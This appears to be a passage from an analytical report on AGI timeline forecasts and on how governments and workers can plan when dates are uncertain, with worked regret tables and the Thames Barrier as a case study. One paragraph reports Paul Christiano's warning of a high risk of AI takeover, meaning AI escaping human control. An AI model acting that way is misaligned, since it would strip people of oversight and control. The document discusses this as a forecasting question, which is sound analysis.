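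The previous year's survey, held a few months before ChatGPT's release, put the first date at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. That difference is much smaller than the one made by the wording. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more detailed definition of AGI in spring 2026. It asked its panel for the year in which more than half the panellists would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with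 a median date of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only "if it does happen", so their unconditional date is later. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Their lower quartile of 2039 implies a 20% chance by then, which is too high for a planner to ignore.

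Metaculus users expected AGI much sooner. Their median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many common definitions. AI companies often name narrower goals. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the company aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company can announce such a target without believing it has an even chance of meeting it.

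A warning may concern a different event. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. A takeover would require AI to escape human control, but not to outperform people at every job. "High risk" could mean 20% or 60%, so nobody can judge whether the warning was accurate as worded.

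| Who gave the date | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if it happens by 2100) |
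| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI under the site's easier criteria | About 2033 (median) |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | By late 2029 ("high risk") |

The medians in the table span 83 years, from 2033 to 2116, and rewording a question for the same group of researchers accounts for 69 of them. Without the 2116 answer, the span is 17 years. Wording may explain much of that too, since Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. But wording doesn't seem to explain everything. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, so machines should meet it before they can do "every task", yet the experts gave it a later date. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than computer scientists do.

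People also disagree when they answer the same question. A quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. A better definition would bring the headline dates closer together but would not remove this disagreement. Some people have also long suspected that forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence comes from a small set of predictions, but the researchers' 2023 forecast of 2047 and the panel's 2026 forecast of 2050 were both 24 years away.

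### Adoption takes its own time

Even if forecasters knew exactly when AI would gain a capability, they still wouldn't know when it would start to affect wages or taxes. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central shaft, and many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

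The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread only as fast as regulation, safety requirements and organisational change allow, whatever it can do in a laboratory. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

Adopting a new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because firms pay immediately for retraining and new procedures but benefit only later. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Users may not notice which part of the curve they are on. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but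 the trial still shows that users' reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect, which makes them a risky basis for economic forecasts.

AI may spread faster than electricity because a capable system could help install itself, for example by rewriting a company's software or training its staff. This is the best reason to doubt that the old delays will recur. But a system can't shorten a waiting period set by law. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but still expects human institutions to lag behind. The paper gives the example of the American drug regulator, which met to discuss the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have caused part of the delay.

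Slow procedures make the near future easier to predict. A hospital that hasn't begun to choose an AI system this year is unlikely to depend on one next year. These delays are much less useful for predicting twenty years ahead, because even a technology that spread as slowly as electricity could have changed most workplaces by then.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend means assuming that the pace of progress doesn't depend on how capable AI already is. That assumption fails if AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

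Suppose AI needs ten units of progress to reach some threshold, where one unit is what it achieves this year. At a steady pace it takes ten years. If each year's progress is instead 20% faster than the last, AI gains 1 unit in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.44 in the third. With yearly acceleration *g*, the total after *n* years is

total = ((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1) ÷ *g*

which passes ten just after the sixth year when *g* is 0.2.

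| Yearly acceleration | Progress after two years | Progress after four years | Threshold reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 years |

After two years, the steady path and the 20% path differ by only a tenth, which noise in test scores could easily hide, but their arrival dates are four years apart. A planner who waits until the acceleration is obvious may therefore lose much of the warning time.

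Research can also get harder as the easier discoveries run out. If each unit of progress requires 20% more work than the one before, and AI raises the amount of research work done by 20% a year, progress stays at one unit a year and the threshold is still ten years away. Some researchers expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to keep progress from speeding up for a long time.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has provided conflicting evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the technology news site Decrypt reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up and that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

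AI's share of coding work grew quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute repeatedly to about 88% of changes.

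On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and fix errors, but Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs on its own. Six months earlier, *DeepMind CEO* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI systems were not yet improving by themselves, though development was clearly getting faster.

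Both accounts from Google could be true. AI may be a major reason the laboratory keeps up its pace, without making that pace faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released three more models, which the October finding may not cover. But more frequent releases don't prove faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvement across more models. The October finding is better evidence about acceleration because it rests on a measured index, although the laboratory chose and measured the index itself.

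A simple calculation shows how AI can write most of the code while research speeds up only a little. If a task takes up a share *a* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose programming takes 40% of their time and AI makes it ten times faster. Research then goes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.7, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

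This limit would disappear if AI took over the other 60% too. MacAskill's paper estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total mental work grows more than 500 times as fast. Growth like that can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year while theirs stays the same. Total research rises by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. The lack of a measurable speed-up at Google in October is therefore weak evidence about 2029.

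METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests some acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that AI is speeding up the company's work, but says that AI able to design its own successor doesn't yet exist and may never exist. People who agree on the size of the speed-up could still disagree about its effects. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy and others doubt it, so METR (2025) helped run a pilot survey on the question with eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters.

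A gradual version of this process would still be fast. In 2018 Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. A finance ministry would notice such growth in its tax receipts and might have a few years to respond. It would have less time if most of the acceleration happened inside laboratories before their models reached customers.

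### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Gordon Moore said his law about computer chips had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The American chip industry wrote that pace into its shared plans.

Expectations of recursive self-improvement may now be having a similar effect. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described self-improving AI as an increasingly important part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that present revenues can't justify the spending. If investors believe the forecast, they fund the computers that might make it come true. If they lose confidence, companies will buy fewer computers and progress may slow, even if the forecast was technically sound.

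A forecast can prevent what it predicts. Suppose a government announces that machines will replace most translators within ten years. Students may choose other subjects, and the resulting shortage could keep fees up for the translators who remain. Similarly, a warning about a dangerous AI system may lead to a law that blocks the system. Anyone who scores these forecasts later will count both as wrong, even though the warning served its purpose.

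The size of this problem depends on who is forecasting. The translator's private guess about 2031 does not affect when AI improves, so the translator can treat the date as outside anyone's control. A finance ministry has to consider how employers and investors will react to what it publishes.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it. For example, anyone who could have explained in 1990 exactly how ChatGPT would work would have invented it then. The course of history is therefore unpredictable where it depends on new knowledge.

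Popper was attacking the belief that history follows laws that allow people to foretell its course. But he accepted some social forecasts, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. He extended the argument to machines, because no calculator can work out today the results it will reach only tomorrow. Better AI forecasters won't remove this limit, since they would also have to predict their own future discoveries.

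One reply to Popper's argument is that people can forecast how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what it will contain, as they do when they extend a price trend. Researchers who estimated when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem got the date badly wrong, but his argument does not imply that their question was unanswerable.

Many effects also depend on knowledge that already exists. By 1997 physicists had known how to build a nuclear bomb for half a century, so forecasting which countries would build one was mainly a question of politics. Similarly, much of AI's effect over the next five years will come from organisations using capabilities that today's models already have. New approaches to building AI are harder to foresee. According to a summary by i-SCOOP, a website about digital business, a Google DeepMind report on possible routes to superintelligence distinguishes improvements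 to current methods from paradigm shifts, which make the range of forecasts very wide.

Popper's argument is strongest for the consequences of discoveries, which depend on what is discovered. A forecaster might correctly predict that AI will make a hundred important discoveries in biology by 2035 and still not know whether they will include a cure for Alzheimer's disease or an easier way to make a weapon. Faster AI research also makes forecasts of its consequences useless sooner. If AI does compress a century of progress into a decade, forecasting 2046 will be at least as hard as forecasting 2025 was in 1925, before penicillin, the atomic bomb and the digital computer.

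### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals people use to judge when AGI might arrive. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. Trends in computing power, investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates get a high rating. *Scaling laws*, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and data, get a medium rating. Specific dates and forecasts of economic effects get a low one.

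The high rating for investment is the hardest to defend. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the companies spending the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those forecasts. Computing power is easier to measure. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, but using more doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

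The shift towards earlier dates may not continue either. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, though his group has since moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

The order of the ranking is still reasonable, but it is bad news for planners such as the translator and the finance ministry. They need to know dates and economic effects, which have the lowest ratings. The signals with high ratings describe what companies put into AI and which way opinion is moving.

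### One, five and twenty years

In recent years, people seem to have been able to forecast scores on AI tests somewhere between one and three years ahead. The AI Digest's respondents showed clear skill at one year, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament showed none at about three years. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions. This range applies to forecasts of how high scores will be or when they will reach a given level, and the direction of change can stay predictable for much longer.

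The table below gives judgements based on the evidence. Nobody has yet scored a twenty-year forecast of modern AI, so the twenty-year entries rely on older records, slow-changing facts and argument. All the entries assume that no catastrophe happens first, which nobody can guarantee even for one year.

| Subject | Years ahead | What can be said | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | Scores will rise on most tests that AI hasn't mastered, by roughly predictable amounts | One-year forecasts have clearly beaten "no change" |
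| Capability | 5 | AI will be much more capable, but it may or may not be able to do most office work | The threshold is unclear, and feedback could change the pace |
| Capability | 20 | AI will do at least what it does now, and has perhaps a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of outperforming strong professionals at nearly all office work | Developers can keep old abilities; the odds come from the 2023 and 2026 surveys, which have no long-range record |
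| Cost | 1 | Today's performance will become several times cheaper | Costs have fallen 13-fold a year on average, and 4.7-fold for older abilities |
| Cost | 5 | It will be far cheaper, by an unknown factor | Extending those two rates for five years gives answers 160 times apart |
| Cost | 20 | It will be cheaper, but no figure is useful | A trend's direction outlasts its noise, but errors in its size accumulate |
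| Adoption | 1 | More people will use AI at work, while most hospitals and courts will run much as they do now | Use has grown slightly faster than forecasters expected, but purchasing and approval take time |
| Adoption | 5 | AI will be routine in much office work and uneven elsewhere | Many firms already use it, but rules and liability differ between fields |
| Adoption | 20 | AI will be part of most kinds of work that it can do reliably | Electrification raised productivity across manufacturing within two to four decades |
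| Employment | 1 | National totals will probably stay near their usual course, though some groups may lose work | Cautious forecasts have been right about totals, while entry-level jobs have fallen in exposed fields |
| Employment | 5 | Some of the tasks under pressure are foreseeable, but the number of jobs isn't | AI's present abilities are visible, but the speed of adoption and the response of demand are in dispute |
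| Employment | 20 | The ages of today's workers are predictable, but their jobs and wages aren't | Populations change slowly; the official forecast for translators barely beat "no change" after nine years |
| Political order | 1 | Most institutions and borders will stay the same, but AI policy could change suddenly | Institutions change slowly, while experts struggle to predict changes of policy |
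| Political order | 5 | Most states will survive, but who will govern them is unclear | Forecasts of borders had some skill at five years; experts struggled to beat extrapolation on changes of leader |
| Political order | 20 | Most states will probably still exist, but how much power they will have is unknown | Skill on borders was slim at 25 years, even before advanced AI |

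## Choosing what to prepare when the date is unknown

A planner who can't tell whether AI will take over most office work in five years or in thirty can still decide which protections to start now. The decision depends mainly on two intervals, which are often easier to estimate than the date. *Warning time* is the time between a clear signal that a harm is coming and the harm itself. *Lead time* is the time between deciding on a protection and having it work.

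### Comparing warning time with lead time

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the harms that matter and the protections that would reduce each one.
2. Estimate the warning time for each harm and the lead time for each protection.
3. Where the lead time is longer, start before the signal comes, which usually means now. Where the warning time is longer, decide which signal to watch for and wait.
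4. Among the protections to start now, prefer those that are useful even if the harm never comes.

A planner can decide whether to wait for the signal without knowing the date of the harm, because the date cancels out. Suppose the harm strikes in year *H*, the signal comes *W* years earlier, and preparation has a lead time of *L* years. A planner who starts at the signal is ready in year *H* − *W* + *L*, which is soon enough only if *L* is no greater than *W*, whatever the value of *H*. Two officials who expect the harm in 2030 and 2060 should therefore agree on whether they can wait for the signal.

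The table applies the test to some invented estimates.

| Harm | Protection | Warning time | Lead time | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's main client leaves | Savings worth six months' spending | One month | 4.5 years | Yes |
| Fees in the translator's field slowly decline | Training in another field | Three years | One year | No, but watch fees |
| Taxes on wages shrink | A change in the tax system | Five years | Four years | Perhaps |
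| AI makes attacks on hospitals easier | Staff who can work without the software | A few weeks | Two years | Yes |

If the translator saves a tenth of income and spends the rest, six months' spending is 45% of a year's income, which takes 4.5 years to save at 10% a year.

The tax change is a borderline case because a signal helps only once people believe it. A fall in wages can look like an ordinary recession at first. If the ministry needs two years of figures to be convinced, it has only three of its five years of warning left, which is too few, so it has to start before the signal appears.

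The test shows when waiting for the signal is too risky, but not that this year is the best time to start. If the harm is forty years away, a system built today will stand idle for decades, and somebody has to pay for its upkeep. But even this problem doesn't require a full forecast of dates. A ministry that starts a year later goes without protection for one extra year, the one that begins *L* years from now. Starting now is therefore better than starting next year if

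*q* × *A* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that the harm strikes in that particular year, *A* is the loss the protection would avoid, and *k* is the cost of having the protection a year earlier. If *A* is 60 and *k* is 1, starting now is worthwhile when *q* is above 1.7%. For a harm that is equally likely every year, that corresponds to even odds of its striking by the mid-2060s. Someone who expects it in 2033 and someone who expects it in 2050 should both start now.

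The simplest way to minimise *expected cost* over a range of possible dates is to multiply each plan's cost in each possible future by the probability of that future, add up the results, and choose the plan with the lowest total. This requires at least rough probabilities, and people may be unable to agree on them under deep uncertainty.

### A sudden shock, a gradual shock or none

Suppose a finance ministry has three options for dealing with a large loss of jobs. It can build and test a standby system now, such as one for paying emergency support, but leave it switched off. It can wait and build the same system when the job losses start. Or it can launch a full programme now. The costs below are invented, and the units could be billions of pounds.

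| Option | Sudden shock | Gradual shock | No shock | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby system now | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 80 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Full programme now | 55 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

The standby system costs 10 to build, and a shock adds 20 for running it and for the harm it fails to prevent. A ministry that waits has time to build the system if the shock is gradual, so its total is also 30. In a sudden shock it has no time to build, and the damage comes to 80. The full programme costs 50 and leaves 5 of harm.

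*Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that arrived. The lowest costs in the three futures are 30, 30 and 0. Subtracting these from the costs in each row gives regrets of 0, 0 and 10 for standby, 50, 0 and 0 for waiting, and 25, 25 and 50 for the full programme. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is standby.

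Expected cost gives the same answer over a wide range of beliefs. Let *s*, *g* and *n* be the chances of a sudden shock, a gradual shock and no shock. Standby costs less on average than waiting if

30*s* + 30*g* + 10*n* < 80*s* + 30*g*

The gradual-shock term cancels out, leaving 10*n* < 50*s*. Standby is therefore better when a sudden shock is more than one fifth as likely as no shock. For example, an official who puts the chance of no shock at 70% should build the standby system if they put the chance of a sudden shock above 14%. The full programme costs more than standby in all three futures, so standby is the better choice of the two however likely each future is.

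Using minimax regret can amount to assuming a probability, even though the rule doesn't require one. Suppose the standby system costs 30 to build instead of 10. Standby then has a total cost of 50 if there is a sudden shock and 30 if there is no shock, while waiting costs 80 and 0. In the third future, both cost 50. Each option has a maximum regret of 30, so they tie under the rule. Their expected costs are equal when a sudden shock and no shock are equally likely, so choosing between these two options by minimax regret amounts to treating those two futures as equally likely. An official who is confident that a sudden shock is ten times less likely than no shock has good reason not to follow the rule.

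The table also shows why the fourth step favours protections with everyday uses. If the original standby system also makes ordinary benefit payments faster, and this is worth 6 in every future, its costs fall to 24, 24 and 4. Even ignoring its new advantage in a gradual shock, it now beats waiting when a sudden shock is more than one fourteenth as likely as no shock. If the everyday benefit were worth 10 or more, the system would pay for itself without any shock.

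### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Three columns are enough for an example, but a real shock could vary in size, speed and the kind of work it affects, and the protection might not work as planned. Analysts at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems like this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

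Robust decision making starts with a plan, whereas conventional analysis starts with a best estimate of the future and looks for the plan that suits it. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions its failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them and test it again. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to choosing a military's mix of munitions without knowing what the next war will require.

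We can apply a small version of this test to the standby system. It might fail in a sudden shock, perhaps because it was built for office workers and the shock hits drivers. The ministry would then bear the full 80 in damage plus the 10 it spent on the system, a total of 90. If the chance of failure is *f*, the average cost in a sudden shock is 30 + 60*f*. Standby is still cheaper than waiting in that future unless *f* is above 83%, but it is more expensive than the full programme, which costs 55, once *f* is above 42%. The ministry should therefore find out whether the system would work for different occupations, which may be much easier than finding out when the shock will come.

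Minimax regret selects one option from a fixed list, while robust decision making shows planners where an option is weak so that they can improve it. But analysts choose the simulated futures to cover many possibilities, so the share in which a plan fails is not its chance of failing. A plan that fails in 5% of them may fail in the most likely ones.

Someone also has to decide what counts as failure, and more simulations won't settle that. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines deep uncertainty to include disagreement over which outcomes matter. A finance minister may call a plan a success if public debt stays under control, while a trade union may judge the same plan by how many people lose their homes.

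One way to repair a weak plan is to let part of it change with circumstances. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. The government decides in advance the highest cost it will accept, so it doesn't have to predict what the cuts will cost.

### Paying to decide later

Planners can estimate the value of being able to decide later. Suppose the ministry could spend 50 on a full programme today. Or it could spend 5 on drafting the law and designing the programme, wait five years, and spend the 50 only if the programme is needed. If the chance of needing it is *p*, waiting costs 5 + 50*p* on average. Ignoring interest, that is less than 50 if *p* is below 90%. Waiting saves money only if the need will be clear in five years and there will still be time to build.

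In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the lead-time test to a government's own ability to respond to AI. They see a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, but they expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, particularly under sensible rules. They therefore want governments to keep their options open, which requires starting now to build the ability to act. They argue that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond in proportion.

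*Adaptive pathways* extend the idea from one delayed decision to a sequence of them. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method for water managers. Planners first define success in measurable terms. For each possible action, they work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough, and estimate when those conditions would arrive in different scenarios. This date is the action's *sell-by date*. They then link the actions into sequences, so that another is ready to take over when one expires. They also choose *signposts*, the facts to monitor, and *triggers*, the values at which a further action starts. They carry out only the actions that are due now and those that keep later ones possible.

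Haasnoot and colleagues draw the sequences in the style of a metro map. In their invented example, the current policy stops meeting its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Two would work for the rest of the century in every scenario, a third would last only about five years, and the fourth would last the century in all scenarios but one. If the fourth is cheap, a planner could reasonably choose it and watch for signs of the scenario in which it fails.

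They also tried the method on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, using scenarios in which the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and the population either falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million. The existing policy for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, looked adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add another ten. The map also showed how one choice could rule out others. If the government installed huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level, it could no longer let the level rise to store extra water for droughts.

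The exact sell-by date doesn't matter in this method. An estimate of about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60, is good enough for water managers because even the earliest date leaves them decades to respond. The translator's expert said three to thirty years, and the earliest date may come before the translator can finish a new qualification, so the signposts have to be much better.

### Moving deadlines on the Thames

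London has managed its flood defences under a plan of this kind since 2012. They include the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes the river when a storm pushes the North Sea up the estuary. Its designers meant it to last until 2030, but engineers later judged that it could work until 2070. According to GIZ (2024), Germany's development agency, a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, so London can't wait until the barrier is failing to start one.

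The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, originally planned to raise the defences downstream by 2040 and upstream by 2065, upgrade or replace the barrier by 2070, and raise the upstream defences again by 2100. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the trigger behind the 2040 deadline as the point when the water level in a flood with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year would exceed 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth.

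The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that reviewers change only the dates of the planned defences, not their heights. If the sea rises faster, the same wall is due sooner. Every five years they check ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the Thames Barrier closes and how many people live nearby, and every ten years they update the whole plan. Meanwhile, the agency protects land it might need for future defences, because buying out a new housing estate would cost far more.

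At Southend the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year after 1990. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that this was in line with the plan's expectations and gave no reason to change the 2070 date for the barrier. But the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought the upstream work forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also allowed ten to fifteen years for planning the downstream work, up from five. The options for the barrier had become closer in value, so the agency kept all of them open.

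The barrier's replacement date came into doubt in August 2026, when senior officials told the *Financial Times* that London may need a new one between 2050 and 2060, as Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. The gates have closed more often than expected and are wearing out faster. A replacement could cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and could take up to 30 years to build.

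| Replacement needed by | Decision due if it takes 20 years | Decision due if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |

If the officials are right, deciding in 2040 is early enough only if the barrier lasts until 2060 and replacing it takes just 20 years, and in the worst case London should have decided six years ago.

The plan has partly worked. London did not have to commit to one expensive barrier in 2012, and reviews of the plan showed that even the planning would take two or three times as long as assumed. But the latest surprise was wear on the existing barrier, while the sea had risen much as expected. The agency was already counting closures and had set a limit of 50 a year on average, a number the barrier reached in the winter of 2013–14, but tracking the right indicator did not ensure that the deadline moved in time.

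Nobody can tell whether London would have done better with a fixed plan. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older warning that following a single plan over time can't prove a planning method works, because proof would require running a rival plan alongside it. The Thames case does show that planners can use the method for over a decade and change their minds in an orderly way. This is weaker evidence than a comparison but better than an invented example.

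### How much preparation is too much?

Some people argue that governments should plan for the earliest plausible date, because being unprepared does more harm than being over-prepared. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s has apparently lost little, since it still has trained staff and ways to test AI systems.

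The opposing case is that over-preparation also does harm, which is easier to overlook partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems. Rules written too early may burden small companies more than large ones, discourage developers from sharing their models openly, or stop people using AI for defence. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument that under-preparation does more harm can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a worse catastrophe.

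The worked table shows how easily this can happen. A fourth future might be a severe shock that costs 350 if the ministry waits, 300 with the standby system and 150 with the full programme. With it added, the maximum regrets become 200, 150 and 50, so minimax regret now favours the full programme, which had come out worse than standby in every earlier comparison. Adding the shock changes the result even though nobody has shown that it is likely.

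Comparing expected costs offers some protection against this, because whoever added the column has to give a probability. Compared with standby, the full programme saves 150 in a severe shock and costs 25 to 40 more in the other futures. It is therefore worth choosing only if the chance of a severe shock is at least 14% to 21%, depending on how likely the other futures are. But the protection weakens as the imagined disaster grows. If the programme would save 1,500 instead of 150, a chance of under 3% is enough.

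At that point it is more useful to ask how much harm a programme would prevent than how likely the catastrophe is. The programme's supporters should have to explain how it would help, because the severity of a catastrophe is not evidence that the programme would prevent it. They should also count the small chances that the programme would cause harm, such as through a badly designed rule that blocks software that hospitals need to defend themselves.

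Doing nothing can also lead to overreaction later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports some preparation partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A government that already has a modest plan may be less likely to adopt drastic measures, though some governments have ignored their plans in a crisis.

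Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute by favouring actions that are useful in many futures, such as building technical expertise inside government. They separate these from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety rules that assume AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs that assumes it isn't. This is sensible advice about what to do first, but it doesn't settle how much to do. Even a useful protection stops being worth expanding at some point, and finding that point requires the kind of rough probabilities that the advice was meant to avoid.

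If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders predict, many protections would not be ready even if work began today. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can finish quickly. In that case, a measure that takes six months may be worth more than one that would do twice as much good but takes five years.

### Matching the trigger to the harm

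A protection that can wait needs a *trigger*, an observable condition set in advance that starts a payment, a review or a policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy has to respond to capability, so testers need access to models before release. Even if a test shows that a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, an attacker may still lack a laboratory or the skill to use one. But for security, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because unnecessary testing does much less harm than an unexpected attack.

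Governments can wait for observed effects, such as falling wages, before changing economic policy, which avoids spending on a disruption that never comes. But Sarma and colleagues point out that room in the budget, the capacity to retrain people and other means of responding take years of legislative and administrative work to create. The trigger should therefore activate a system that already exists, because a ministry that only starts building one at that point is in the "wait" row of the table.

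No single AI milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy, even though AI systems have passed professional examinations, mastered tests that were supposed to last for years and gained users extremely quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their importance once AI reaches them. They therefore prefer to use indicators for continuing assessment rather than as triggers for an automatic government response.

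Yet they also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, which is in tension with their other advice. The record may be weaker evidence against triggers than it looks. Hardly anyone had agreed beforehand what a government should do when a machine reached a milestone such as passing a law exam, so the record shows that governments tend to ignore events they haven't planned for. It doesn't show how they would treat a threshold written into law, with money set aside.

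The think tank IFP has proposed a response tied to a threshold. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. The measure would restrict nothing until companies passed that level. The government would then give them incentives to shift computing power and staff toward spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

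### Setting the level

A trigger has to be precise enough that people can't argue about whether it has been reached. One of Sarma and colleagues' examples is an AI system that can complete "multiweek" software projects on its own. At the recent pace of METR's measurements, AI would go from projects of one working week to projects of two in under four months, and to projects of ten in about a year. Two weeks and ten weeks are both "multiweek", so people could argue for eight months about whether the trigger had been reached.

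Their other example of a trigger is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Whether that has happened depends on what counts as substantial automation. At Google, 91% of code changes had heavy AI involvement, but only about 12% went through without repeated human help. If code changes stand for research as a whole, the first figure is far above the threshold and the second is well below it.

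The level also has to allow for the lead time. If a danger begins at some level of a rising quantity, the trigger has to sit lower by the amount the quantity will rise while the protection is being prepared. On the Thames, with the sea rising 3.6 mm a year and a lead time of 30 years, that is about 11 cm below the limit. For a quantity that doubles every *d* months, with a lead time of *L* months, the calculation is

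trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

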